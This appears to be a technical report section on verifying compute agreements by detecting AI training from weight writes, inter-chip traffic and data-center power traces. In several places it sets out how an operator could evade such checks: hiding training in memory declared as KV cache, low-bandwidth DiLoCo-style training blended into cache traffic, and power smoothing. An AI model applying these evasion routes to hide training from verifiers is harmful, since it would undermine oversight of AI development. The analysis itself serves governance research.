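One way to compare weights is to hash them. A cryptographic hash turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single bit gives a completely different string. The monitor can store this string without keeping or revealing the weights. Hashing has to read every byte, but it can be quick if the accelerator does the work. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that an ordinary processor can take several minutes to hash a 100 GB model. On a GPU, they expect memory speed to be the limit, so hashing a terabyte could take seconds under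 ideal conditions.

Sampling is cheaper. The monitor reads a random selection of weights and compares them with their earlier values. If a fraction q of the weights has changed, the chance that a sample of k weights includes at least one of them is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If 1 percent of the weights have changed, a sample of 1,000 weights detects the change more than 99.99 percent of the time. The fraction of weights that change can be well below 100 percent even in full training, because some updates change the 32-bit master copy by too little to alter the 16-bit weight. With LoRA, a sample of 1,000 drawn from the original and added weights together would detect a change about 98 percent of the time if all the added weights had changed. A sample drawn only from the original weights would never detect it. These figures assume that the operator can't influence which weights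 the monitor reads or what it reports.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for recording weights on the chip. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly pause the chip and copy its share of the weights to storage controlled by the operator. It would also hash the copy and store the hash where the operator can't alter it. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in other weights beforehand.

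Inspectors would later visit a random selection of chips and collect the hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to supply a record of the training that produced the weights, including the data and settings, and the verifier would check that this record leads to the logged weights. Inspectors don't need to see every chip, because a large run leaves snapshots on thousands of them. In Shavit's main example, the operator owns 100,000 chips and each logs a snapshot every ten days on average. For a threshold of about 10^25 operations, 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of finding evidence of a violation within 30 days. The calculation assumes that the run reaches at least twice the threshold and that inspection would reveal firmware tampering.

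The burden on the operator depends mainly on the pauses, since the other chips in a training run may have to wait while one chip's memory is copied. Copying 10 GB to the host computer takes about 0.3 seconds at 32 GB per second, the rate Spoczynski and Melara give for a current connection. A run on 10,000 chips would have about 1,000 such pauses a day. If each pause stopped the whole run, the run would lose about five minutes a day, or 0.4 percent of its time.

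Shavit designed the snapshots to show what kind of training took place, but the verifier can't determine from them alone which chips are training. He writes that there is no straightforward way to tell a training job from unrelated work such as climate modeling. Until there is, some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the scheme could cover only the chips the operator let the verifier monitor. He is more optimistic about inference, because the verifier could check a snapshot of a served model's weights in much the same way.

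The hashes might also help distinguish training from serving without the full procedure. If 10,000 chips serve copies of one model, all split the same way, their snapshots should produce the same few hashes. Snapshots from a training run should almost never match unless the chips took them between the same two updates. This would work only if the firmware hashed the weights and nothing else.

### Finding the weights in memory

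That condition is hard to meet because a chip's memory isn't labeled. Different programs put the weights in different places, and the hardware stores them like any other numbers. Heim and colleagues suggest watching for writes to the region that holds the weights, reasoning that weights and activations are typically the only large structures in memory. That assumption doesn't suit serving, where the KV cache can be several times larger than the weights and the chip writes to it for every token.

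Hashing all of memory would therefore give a different result every time, even on a chip that only runs inference. The monitor has to leave out the cache, so it needs a reliable map of what is stored where. Shavit offers two ways to get one. The firmware could log the regions that the operator says contain weights, along with a copy of the program running on the chip, and inspectors could later check the two against each other. Alternatively, a server trusted by the verifier could approve each program before the chip would run it, which Shavit describes as more invasive.

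A monitor that maps only the weights could miss training, because the operator could be training a different model in the memory it has declared as cache. In the earlier example, the cache takes up 980 GB, which is enough for the standard training state of a model with 61 billion weights. The declared weights would stay unchanged during this training, so the monitor would also have to establish that the rest of the memory holds a cache.

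*SILK* (2026) describes a guard between the memory and the accelerator that protects a serving model from tampering. The guard checks weights against fixed tags prepared in advance, but gives the KV cache new check values as the accelerator writes it. A similar guard could refuse or report any change to the weights. However, the design relies on trusted descriptions of which data is which, so someone would still have to check that the operator hadn't supplied false ones.

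### Innocent reasons for writes

Even with a perfect map, a change in the weights doesn't always mean training. Loading a model writes its weights into memory, and operators replace models when they release a new version or when demand shifts between products. Some operators serve many customers from one base model and swap in a small LoRA adapter for each. For a 70-billion-weight model, an adapter of the size used above takes about 0.5 GB at 16 bits, and a busy server might change adapters often.

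Loading weights should look different from training if monitoring is detailed enough. A load replaces the weights once, while training repeatedly changes them by small amounts. Loaded weights also come from outside the chip, whereas training computes the new values on the chip. The simplest test may be to compare the new weights with a list of approved models and adapters. A served model should match an entry, and a model still in training should not, unless the operator has registered every intermediate version.

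Such a list would need regular maintenance. Spoczynski and Melara note that fine-tuning, compression and other changes each require a new measurement, and that a LoRA adapter needs its own measurement linked to that of the base model. They describe deployments with thousands of model variants, and any variant missing from the list would cause a false alarm. A few systems also update weights while they serve, so writing to the weights can be both training and part of the permitted service.

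### What exists today

No one appears to have published a built and tested monitor that detects training from weight writes. Scher and Thiergart's medium rating is a forecast, and the only earlier work they cite for it is the table by Heim and colleagues. However, working tools do parts of this monitoring for other purposes.

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects altered weights in a language model while the model is serving requests. It is meant to catch hardware faults and attacks that flip individual bits in memory. The system runs a fixed test prompt through the model and compares the last layer's output with a stored reference. On an A100, it detected more than 94 percent of single-bit changes and nearly all changes of several bits, and added about 1 to 7.7 percent to running time. A training update changes far more than a few bits, so the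 method should detect one easily. But it tests only the model it is pointed at, so an operator who controls the software could run the test on an untouched copy.

Hashing on the accelerator also works, at least for small models. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes a model's weights in GPU memory to confirm that nobody has tampered with a downloaded file. It can produce one hash for the whole model or one per layer, which would show a verifier which layers had changed. On the largest model tested, GPT2-XL, it ran up to 269 times faster than a CPU and needed only 54 MB of extra memory. GPT2-XL has 1.6 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the person running the tool is honest.

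The main obstacle is letting a verifier read memory without interference from the operator. Recent NVIDIA chips have a confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's work from the owner of the machine. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that in this mode the chip restricts who can read its main memory but doesn't encrypt the contents. The weights are therefore unencrypted, but a monitor outside the protected area can't read them. A monitor inside would need the operator's cooperation, along with proof that the operator hadn't modified the monitor. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation, which would provide such proof, as a future capability of their system.

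*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes sealing a separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the accelerator. The processor could read the accelerator's memory directly through the standard connection between a chip and its host computer. Scher and Thiergart suggest that such a processor could save snapshots of memory and compare them with the operator's declared work. They estimate that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. The processor would still need the memory map and the list of approved models. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include Shavit's snapshots among the existing proposals. However, they list which indicators to use, and how to make them withstand deliberate manipulation, as open research questions.

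## What calculation predicts about traffic between chips

Large models don't fit on one chip, so training and serving both send data between chips constantly. This traffic passes through cables and switches, where a verifier can measure it without reading the chips' memory. Traffic between servers is the only indicator that Scher and Thiergart graded as highly feasible. Calculation supports that grade for conventional training, in which groups of chips exchange over a million times as much data as a serving group needs for its text. Newer methods of training and serving shrink this gap and can reverse it.

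### Four ways to divide a model

Developers combine four ways of dividing the work among chips.

**Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model. The groups exchange data to combine their gradients at every training step, but during serving they have no gradients to combine. *RPEG* (2026), which models the cost of training language models to reason, sets this traffic to zero whenever a model is only generating or scoring text.

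**Tensor parallelism** splits each matrix multiplication across chips. Each chip computes a partial result, and an all-reduce adds these up to give the layer's output. *RPEG* counts two all-reduces per layer in each forward pass. Tensor parallelism works best inside a single server because these exchanges are so frequent, as Tarraga-Moreno, Escudero-Sahuquillo and colleagues point out in *Understanding Intra-Node Communication in HPC Systems and Datacenters* (2025).

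**Pipeline parallelism** places successive layers on different chips. Each chip passes its activations to the next one, and in training it also passes gradients back to the previous one.

**Expert parallelism** is for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Different chips hold different experts, so at each of these layers the chips have to send each token's activations to the chips holding its experts and collect the results.

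| Method | What the chips send | In training | In serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for every weight | Once per step | Nothing |
| Tensor | Partial results of each layer | Every layer, forward and backward | Every layer, forward only |
| Pipeline | Activations passed between stages | Forward, with gradients coming back | Forward only |
| Expert | Activations to and from experts | Every expert layer, forward and backward | Every expert layer, forward only |

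### Serving uses all-reduces too

A monitor that flagged every all-reduce as training would also flag most large-scale serving. According to *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025), the all-reduce is the main collective operation in tensor-parallel serving. An 80-layer model performs 160 all-reduces per decoded token, or 6,400 per second at 40 tokens per second. Profiler traces in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) confirm that the count depends only on the number of layers and decode steps.

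Message size is more informative. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, give a formula for each kind of data:

- activations = B × T × d × s bytes
- gradients = N × s bytes

Here B is the number of sequences the chips process together, T is the number of tokens in each, d is the width of the model's layers, s is the number of bytes per value, and N is the number of weights. Decoding handles one new token per user at a time, so T is 1. For a model with 70 billion weights and a width of 8,192, decoding for eight users with 16-bit numbers produces messages of about 131 KB. The same model's gradients total 140 GB, about a million times as much.

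Prefill closes most of that gap because activations grow with the amount of text. A prompt of 8,192 tokens needs 160 messages of 134 MB each, or 21 GB in total, so seven such prompts produce as much all-reduce traffic as the gradients of the whole model. Total volume within a group is therefore a poor way to distinguish training from inference. Gradients are distinctive because their size does not depend on how much text the chips process, and because they pass once per step between groups that would not need to communicate during inference.

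A monitor also shouldn't depend on the name of the operation. When training shards the optimizer state across chips, two exchanges typically replace the all-reduce. One gives each chip the summed gradients for its share of the weights, and the other distributes the updated weights. Together they move about as many bytes as the all-reduce, so counting bytes between groups works in both cases.

### The gap between gradients and text

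Scher and Thiergart give an example based on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. At two bytes per weight, its gradients take up about 810 GB. Each group has to send that much and receive the average once per step, and a step took about 6.2 seconds, so the traffic is 131 GB/s in each direction. This is a low estimate because common all-reduce methods move up to twice as much data.

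The serving estimate starts from Meta's reported prefill speed of about 5,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, which scales to 40,000 for a group of 128. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one, and the group takes in 85 KB/s of text. Decode is slower and sends out about 17 KB/s. Gradient traffic is thus about 1.5 million times the text traffic.

Even so, the gradients may use little of the network's capacity. Divided among 128 chips, they average about 1 GB/s per chip, or 2 percent of what a 400 Gb/s connection can carry. If each chip sent its share all at once, the transfer would occupy the connection for about 0.13 seconds of each step. The verifier would therefore look for a short burst at regular intervals. How clearly that burst stands out has to be determined from measurements of production clusters and experiments with on-chip counters.

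### A cap on traffic between groups

Scher and Thiergart propose a bandwidth limit based on this gap. Each group of 128 chips would keep its fast internal links, but special equipment would limit traffic in or out of the group to 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s). That is somewhat more than the 85 KB/s needed for text, but at that rate a single exchange of gradients for the 405B model would take about 75 days. Inspectors could check the equipment with visits and cameras, without seeing the operator's code, weights or data.

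O'Gara and colleagues describe two related designs. One configures a fixed set of chips as a pod with weak links to the outside. The other sets an adjustable cap on how many chips an operator can link or on the total bandwidth between them. Scher and Thiergart's version has the advantage of working with chips already in use.

Each group could still train models on its own. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a group of 128 H100s can perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days. That is 4 percent of the European threshold of 10^25, so the verifier could ignore such runs and concentrate on preventing groups from combining. The permitted group size would have to shrink as chips get faster.

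The operator could also combine groups with pipeline parallelism instead of data parallelism. The groups would then exchange activations, which take up less space than gradients. Even in a case that favors the operator, Scher and Thiergart calculate that only 12.5 tokens per second could pass through the capped link. If compression improved this by a factor of 100, training would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run.

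### Training that communicates less

The cap leaves a much smaller margin against training methods that need little bandwidth. The best known is DiLoCo, in which each group trains separately for many steps before the groups share how their weights have changed. Compression can also make each exchange smaller. Scher and Thiergart assume that each technique cuts traffic by a factor of 100, which lowers their estimate from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. The cap would still make this training about 100 times slower, but the traffic is only about 150 times that of text. They describe the adjustment as rough and a large source of error.

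Developers have since trained much larger models this way. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 sites contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips. The model performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. By the 6N rule, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/80 as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

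The paper reports updates more than 146 times smaller than uncompressed 32-bit updates. Compared with exchanging 16-bit gradients at every step, compressing the updates and exchanging them less often reduced each site's uploads about 2,200-fold. The same reduction would bring traffic in the Llama example down to about 60 MB/s. Downloads fell much less, because each site downloaded the updates from all the others.

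Lidin and colleagues report that the sites spent 94.5 percent of their time computing and that their links carried at most 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. But each update was about 2 GB, which would take nearly two and a half minutes to upload at 110 Mb/s. The reported pause in computing was only 70 seconds, so the connections were probably faster than stated.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports a simulation of training a 5-billion-weight model across eight data centers. Keeping the chips computing 95 percent of the time required 198 Gb/s of bandwidth with ordinary data parallelism but only 0.84 Gb/s with Decoupled DiLoCo. Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model across sites in the United States about as fast as in one data center. On models with up to 9 billion weights, benchmark scores were close to those from conventional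 training.

Google's method also changes the timing of the traffic. Groups send pieces of the model in the background without waiting for one another, so the whole run never exchanges gradients at the same moment. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further and doesn't require every group to return to exactly the same weights. A monitor built to find a large, simultaneous exchange at every step could miss both methods.

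It isn't clear how much further compression can go. In Google's tests, 4-bit updates raised the model's loss by 0.09 percent, while 2-bit updates raised it by 32 percent. The volunteers' run used 2-bit values, but with a different scheme. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over long-distance fiber and concluded that updates need between 1 and 5 bits per value, but the models were small and nobody has measured what a language model needs late in training. His figures do show that distance is little obstacle to such training. One wavelength of light on a 1,000-kilometer fiber could carry a 5-bit update for all 405 billion weights in under three seconds.

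None of these results reaches the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart assumed, so 13.1 MB/s still looks like a reasonable allowance for a determined operator. Ansari relays a warning that the value of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training can now use two orders of magnitude less bandwidth. That reduction is a serious problem for a cap near ordinary network speeds, but it matters less for a 1 Mb/s cap, since a hundredth of 131 GB/s is still more than 10,000 times the limit.

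These methods still leave plenty of gradient traffic inside each group. In the volunteers' run, the eight chips at a site divided the weights, gradients and optimizer state among themselves and had to exchange data at every step. The verifier would have to measure traffic within servers to see this, and tensor-parallel serving also produces heavy traffic there.

### Serving that sends the KV cache

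The figure of 85 KB/s for serving assumes that each group handles a request from start to finish. Many operators now run prefill on one set of chips and decode on another. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls this the standard design for large-scale serving. The prefill chips have to send the KV cache to the decode chips, and the cache is far larger than the text. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) gives the size per token as:

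bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × dimension of each head × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the cache stores both a key and a value. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 dimensions each, so with 16-bit numbers the cache takes up about 0.5 MB per token. At Scher and Thiergart's rate of 40,000 tokens per second, a group doing only prefill would send out about 20 GB/s, which is 240,000 times the text traffic and about a sixth of the gradient traffic.

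With some models, inference traffic comes even closer to training traffic. *Prefill-as-a-Service* reports that eight H200s running MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 Gb/s of cache data on prompts of 32,000 tokens. At that rate, 128 chips would send out about 120 GB/s, almost the same as the gradient traffic in the Llama example.

Hybrid models send less because most of their layers store a fixed amount of data however long the text is. In the paper's comparisons of similar models, this cut cache traffic by a factor of 4 to 13. Moonshot tested an internal hybrid model with a trillion weights and calculated that 32 chips doing prefill would send an average of 13 Gb/s to another data center. That is about 15 times the bandwidth that Google's simulated training needed. Serving could therefore produce more traffic between two data centers than training does.

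At 17 bits per token, the trillion-weight model's incoming text would exceed the cap. The model prefilled about 17,800 tokens per second on eight H200s, which scales to 285,000 for a group of 128. That much text takes 605 KB/s, nearly five times the cap. Scher and Thiergart expect that operators could compress tokens to less than one bit each, which would bring the text under the cap. Without that compression, the cap would have to rise to about 5 Mb/s, and low-communication training would be only about 20 times slower instead of 100.

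The table compares these rates for a group of 128 chips. All except the training rates of 13.1 MB/s and 131 GB/s involve some scaling from other group sizes or models.

| Traffic in one direction | Rate | Multiple of the 1 Mb/s cap |
|---|---|---|
| Text, Llama 3.1 405B prefill | 85 KB/s | 0.7 |
| Text, trillion-weight hybrid model | 605 KB/s | 5 |
| Training, with the reduction Scher and Thiergart assume | 13.1 MB/s | 105 |
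| Training, with the upload reduction of Lidin and colleagues | 60 MB/s | 480 |
| KV cache, trillion-weight hybrid model | 6.4 GB/s | 51,000 |
| KV cache, Llama 3.1 405B | 20 GB/s | 165,000 |
| KV cache, MiniMax-M2.5 | 120 GB/s | 960,000 |
| Training, conventional data parallelism | 131 GB/s | 1,050,000 |

A group of 128 chips has room for both prefill and decode, so the cap would still allow them to run on separate chips, but it would make serving less flexible. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), systems such as Moonshot's Mooncake choose decode chips by how busy they are and send them the full cache at every turn of a conversation. Under the cap, they could choose only among chips in the same group.

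A served model would also have to fit within one group. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model with a width of 8,192 sends each token to 8 experts in each of 60 layers. The chips would exchange up to 16 MB per token, about 30 times the size of Llama's cache entry.

### Measuring traffic or limiting it

Measuring traffic doesn't require changing the operator's network, but the readings have to be interpreted. Judging by volume alone would mistake some training for inference and some inference for training. The direction and timing of the traffic should help, since a KV cache moves mostly one way and in amounts that follow demand, while conventional gradient traffic is equal in both directions and the same size at every step. No one has published a detection rate for a classifier that uses this difference in traffic between groups of chips.

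A verifier could also calculate how much traffic the declared work should produce and look for a surplus. This should work well against conventional training on chips that supposedly serve whole requests, because the surplus would be enormous. The check is much weaker when the declared work includes moving caches. Low-communication training at 13 to 60 MB/s would add 0.3 percent or less to a legitimate flow of 20 GB/s, which is probably too little to notice when demand changes from minute to minute.

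A cap avoids this problem because it slows down large training runs whatever the traffic looks like, but it also slows permitted work. Loading the 405B model through a 1 Mb/s link would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that allows full speed at intervals, for example once every 48 hours. The verifier would need to check what passed through during those periods, perhaps by comparing it with a list of approved models. Images, audio and video might exceed the cap, so groups that produce them would need separate oversight.

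The cap also works only if data has no other way out of the group. Scher and Thiergart mention enclosures that block radio signals, in case someone hides a transmitter among the chips, and they expect these security problems to be solvable. They rate the approach as highly feasible, with a development time of under two years. They are less confident about how long it would last, since a government that left an agreement could reconnect its chips. A cap would also do little to limit training that uses most of its computing to run models that generate data.

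Measurement is more practical for a cloud provider, which already controls its network and can ask a tenant about unusual traffic. A cap makes more sense under an international agreement that reserves certain chips for serving, because the owner may be a state willing to pay to disguise training as serving. The owner couldn't use those chips together for a large training run, even a permitted one, until inspectors agreed to lift the cap.

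## What production clusters show in power and network traces

If the calculations are right, training should make thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange data at every step. Companies that run large clusters have measured parts of this pattern, mostly to save money on networks and electricity. Their users had no reason to hide anything, so the measurements show what undisguised training looks like. The most detailed production data come from 2022 and 2023. Newer measurements are finer-grained, but most come from small research clusters.

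### Traffic between servers

*TOPOOPT* (Wang, Khazraee and colleagues, 2022) studied hundreds of training jobs in Meta's production clusters. Most jobs used 32 to 700 GPUs and ran for more than 10 hours, and the longest 10% ran for more than four days. For four of the jobs, the paper maps how much data each server sent to every other server. Each job's map stayed the same in every training step. All four maps had a ring pattern, because Meta's usual all-reduce passes data around a ring of servers. The remaining traffic depended on how Meta had divided the model.

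The researchers also measured six jobs as the number of GPUs rose from 8 to 128. Communication took a growing share of each step, up to 60 percent. The earlier estimate of about 2 percent for Llama 3.1 405B covered only the gradients sent between groups and assumed they used the connection's full speed, whereas this measurement covered all the time the jobs spent communicating.

The repetition of traffic may be a more reliable sign of training than its volume. *TOPOOPT* calculates that copying a whole 22 GB recommendation model to each of 16 servers leads to 44 GB of all-reduce transfers. Placing the largest tables on separate servers cuts the largest transfer to 4 GB. An operator would do this for speed, and the traffic would still repeat at every step.

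Rajasekaran, Ghobadi and Akella (2023), in *CASSINI*, recorded how traffic rises and falls within a step. They used a test cluster of 24 servers with one A100 each, not a production cluster. The pattern depended on how they divided the model:

- **Data parallelism** (GPT-1 on four servers) produced almost no traffic in the forward pass, then heavy traffic during the backward pass and all-reduce.
- **Pipeline parallelism** (GPT-2 on two servers) produced three small peaks in the forward pass, then a long heavy period.
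- **Tensor parallelism** (GPT-3 on two servers) produced about 25 Gb/s throughout both passes, with a short gap while the servers loaded data.
- **All three combined** (GPT-3 on eight servers) produced six rises and falls of different sizes.

Each pattern repeated for as long as the training settings stayed the same. Rajasekaran and colleagues used this regularity to schedule jobs that share a network link, so that one job sends data while another computes. This cut average completion times by a factor of up to 1.6. Scheduling jobs this way can also make a shared link look steadily busy even when each job has clear pauses, so a verifier would need to separate the traffic by job.

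Neither study measured serving, which also produces periodic traffic because tensor-parallel decode repeats the same exchanges for every token. The traces therefore confirm that training traffic is periodic, but not that periodicity distinguishes it from serving. Meta's jobs were also far smaller than the runs that current laws cover, and they logged their own traffic. A verifier dealing with an uncooperative operator would have to measure traffic from the network instead. Since these studies, the low-communication methods described earlier have made it possible to train large models without a heavy exchange between sites at every step.

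### Power at the level of a row

The clearest production comparison of training and serving comes from Microsoft's cloud. Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023), in *POLCA*, wanted to know whether the company could safely install more servers than its power supply was designed for. They recorded the power of whole rows of server racks every two seconds. The published version, *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024), gives these results as shares of the power set aside for the servers:

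| | Training clusters | Serving clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power | 97% | 79% |
| Pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small short-term changes |
| Largest change within 2 seconds | 37.5% | 9% |

Training and inference can be told apart by power draw only when many servers are measured together. A single server reached its chips' rated power in both, because prefill is as demanding as training. But users send prompts at different times, so prefill peaks on different servers rarely coincide and total power stays fairly smooth. In training, all the servers peak and pause together.

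In these clusters, a threshold anywhere between 9 and 37.5 percent would have separated the largest training swing from the largest serving swing. The table doesn't show how often training swings were large enough to cross such a threshold, so we can't derive a detection rate from it. Mixed use would narrow the gap. If a training job took up a quarter of a row and the other servers drew steady power, a 37.5 percent swing would shrink to about 9 percent of the row's supply.

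*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, shows the same behavior in a much larger job on H100s. Each chip drew close to its rated power while computing and could fall close to idle while exchanging data or saving a copy of the model. The paper puts the resulting swings at tens or hundreds of megawatts. As a rough check, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100 drew about 73 watts when idle and 696 watts under a stress test, so 100,000 of them switching between those levels together would produce a swing of about 62 megawatts.

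Most of the fluctuation in the production trace fell between one cycle every five seconds and three cycles per second (0.2 to 3 Hz). A meter must take at least two readings per cycle to follow a pattern, so Microsoft's row-level readings, taken every two seconds, could follow only the slowest part of that range. A verifier would need more than six readings per second to cover all of it.

### How much the swings vary

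Some training produces only a shallow dip in power. When Patel and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on a server with eight A100s, power at the end of each step fell to 75 percent of the rated level for RoBERTa, 50 percent for GPT-NeoX and 20 percent, the chips' idle power, for Flan-T5. RoBERTa also had a smaller dip about halfway through its one-second step, between the forward and backward passes.

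Some training has no regular dip in power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), which uses measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory and a commercial provider, reports a flat power draw for shallow image-recognition networks. For deeper networks, power draw alternated between high and low in a square wave, visible both on the chip and for the whole server. A detector that relies on the square wave would therefore miss some smaller training jobs, although the models that worry regulators are deep.

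Absolute power draw is a poor guide too. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) found that a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kW during training, 18 percent below its rating, even with the chips almost fully used. Larger batches of images cut the energy needed to train one model by a factor of four. A verifier who estimated the amount of training from rated power or total energy could be badly wrong.

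Vercellino and colleagues provide two of the more detailed public profiles, with readings every tenth of a second on up to 64 H100s at a US national laboratory. One job fine-tuned Llama 2 70B with LoRA. After about three minutes of start-up, power fluctuated rapidly with occasional lulls, and the fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers. This set-up moved much more data than LoRA itself requires, because it divided the whole model among the chips and kept some of it in the host computers' memory. The job shows that LoRA fine-tuning can produce visible power swings, but LoRA produces little gradient traffic, so other set-ups might draw steadier power.

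The other job trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its power ranged from about 12 to 48 kW on 64 chips. Some of the largest swings came when the job paused training to test the model by generating images, which is inference.

### Serving can repeat as well

The Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training. That fits Microsoft's row-level data from 2023, but it is less certain for single servers and newer serving methods.

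In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs on several NVIDIA chips, with readings every tenth of a second. When they kept a fixed number of requests running, the requests tended to start and finish together, and power rose and fell each time a new set replaced the old one. They call this the serving counterpart of a training step. However, fine-tuning power dropped almost to the chips' baseline whenever the job saved a copy of the model, while continuous serving had no such drop.

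Irregular demand removed that difference. When requests were sparse or came in bursts, the chips fell idle between them, and the range of a server's power draw widened from about 20 watts to 1,100 watts. The timing of requests affected the shape of the power trace more than any other factor tested. Heavy demand kept chips near their power limit with few swings.

The regularity of serving could also help a verifier check declared work against a power meter. *LLM-PowerTrace* includes a formula that predicts a server's power from the model, the chip and a log of active requests. Its median error for average power was 2.7 percent across the runs used to fit it, and 1.3 to 6.1 percent on sets of runs not used for fitting. Predicting the second-by-second trace was harder, with a median correlation of 0.83 on replayed real traffic. As with the energy check described earlier, the request log would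 have to be trustworthy.

These were controlled runs on a few chips each, so they don't show whether the repetition would persist in a large cluster. Patel and colleagues attribute the smoothness of serving to different servers handling unrelated requests. In their study, even a model with 176 billion weights fit on one server with eight GPUs. Operators now spread some models over many servers, which must synchronize to produce each token. They also process large batches of stored prompts with no user waiting, and Vercellino and colleagues expect such work to run close to rated power. Either practice could make serving look more like training at the row level.

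No production power trace of the newest multi-server systems appears to be public. Cloud companies treat such data as commercially sensitive. Vercellino and colleagues note that even the trace published by Microsoft and its partners covers only a few minutes and has no absolute scale. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) had to use synthetic power data because of this shortage of public data.

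### Identifying jobs from labeled readings

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released 3,430 labeled jobs for building classifiers, taken from a university cluster with V100 chips, an older NVIDIA model. The task was to use about 60 seconds of readings to identify which of 26 neural network designs a job was running. The seven readings per chip were processor and memory utilization, used and free memory, two temperatures, and power.

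The best of the researchers' baseline methods was right 93.0 percent of the time when given a minute of data from the middle of a job. It used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and relied on how the seven readings varied together. On the first minute of a job, the best score was only 83.2 percent, probably because loading data looks much the same for every model. The fine-tuning and serving runs in *LLM-PowerTrace* also began with similar start-up periods, so a verifier should probably ignore the first few minutes of any job.

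This accuracy is little evidence that the classifier can distinguish training from serving, because every labeled job was a training job. More than 85 percent of the jobs ran image models, and the only language models were BERT and a smaller version of it. The accuracy may also be inflated. A job that used several chips contributed several sets of readings, and if these were split between the training and test data, the classifier would have been tested on jobs it had partly seen.

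The challenge does show that ordinary readings reveal a lot about a cooperative user's work. Variation in utilization and power was among the most useful features, which fits Rahman and Tajdari's later decision to rely on rhythm instead of absolute levels. The 2026 collection now offers labeled runs of language-model training and inference, although its creators used them to model power and energy, not to test a classifier.

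### Why data centers smooth the swings

The power swings that might reveal training can also damage the grid. According to NVIDIA, power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, while a training cluster changes its demand within seconds. Repeated swings are also dangerous because parts of the grid have natural frequencies at which small pushes build into large oscillations. These frequencies range from about 0.16 cycles per second for long transmission lines to more than 100 for turbine shafts, according to Choukse and colleagues. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida caused a growing oscillation that stopped only when operators shut the unit down. The unit was driving the grid with about 200 megawatts, and Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could exceed that.

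Utilities can therefore limit how quickly a data center's power demand changes and how much it fluctuates at particular frequencies. The paper's example of a restricted range, 0.1 to 20 cycles per second, includes the whole band in which its own training trace was strongest.

In 2023 the main remedy was to slow the chips down. Patel and colleagues found that limiting their clock speed reduced peak server power by 22 percent for two models, at a cost of 10 percent of training speed. By 2025, operators had three more targeted options:

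| Method | Stated effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Software that adds filler work during pauses | Can keep power as high as the chip's rated level | Slows training by less than 5%, wastes energy and uses host processors |
| Smoothing built into NVIDIA's GB200 | Limits how fast power changes and how far it falls | Used 10.5% more energy in a simulation, and still leaves swings of at least 20% of rated power |
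| Energy storage in each rack | Charges during pauses and supplies power during peaks, without wasting energy | Needs extra hardware, and slow swings are the hardest to absorb |

The figures come from Choukse and colleagues, who tested the GB200 feature on an artificial workload and then simulated its effect on the production trace. They also simulated the storage option. They recommend combining storage with on-chip smoothing because neither meets every requirement alone. For example, the GB200 feature would not be enough if a utility allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts.

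Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes filler software as one of several methods the company has adopted in its cloud. Oracle reports smaller power fluctuations with little loss of training speed, although the published demonstration uses a synthetic workload. Oracle says the built-in hardware lasts one to two years, depending on use, and isn't a practical long-term solution. Choukse and colleagues had called its expected life reasonable compared with a chip's usual five years, but noted that only years of real use would show how long it lasts.

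Choukse and colleagues also ask developers to explore training methods in which the chips don't all pause at once. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo already works this way across groups of chips. It was designed to keep training through hardware failures, but it should also reduce power swings across a whole site.

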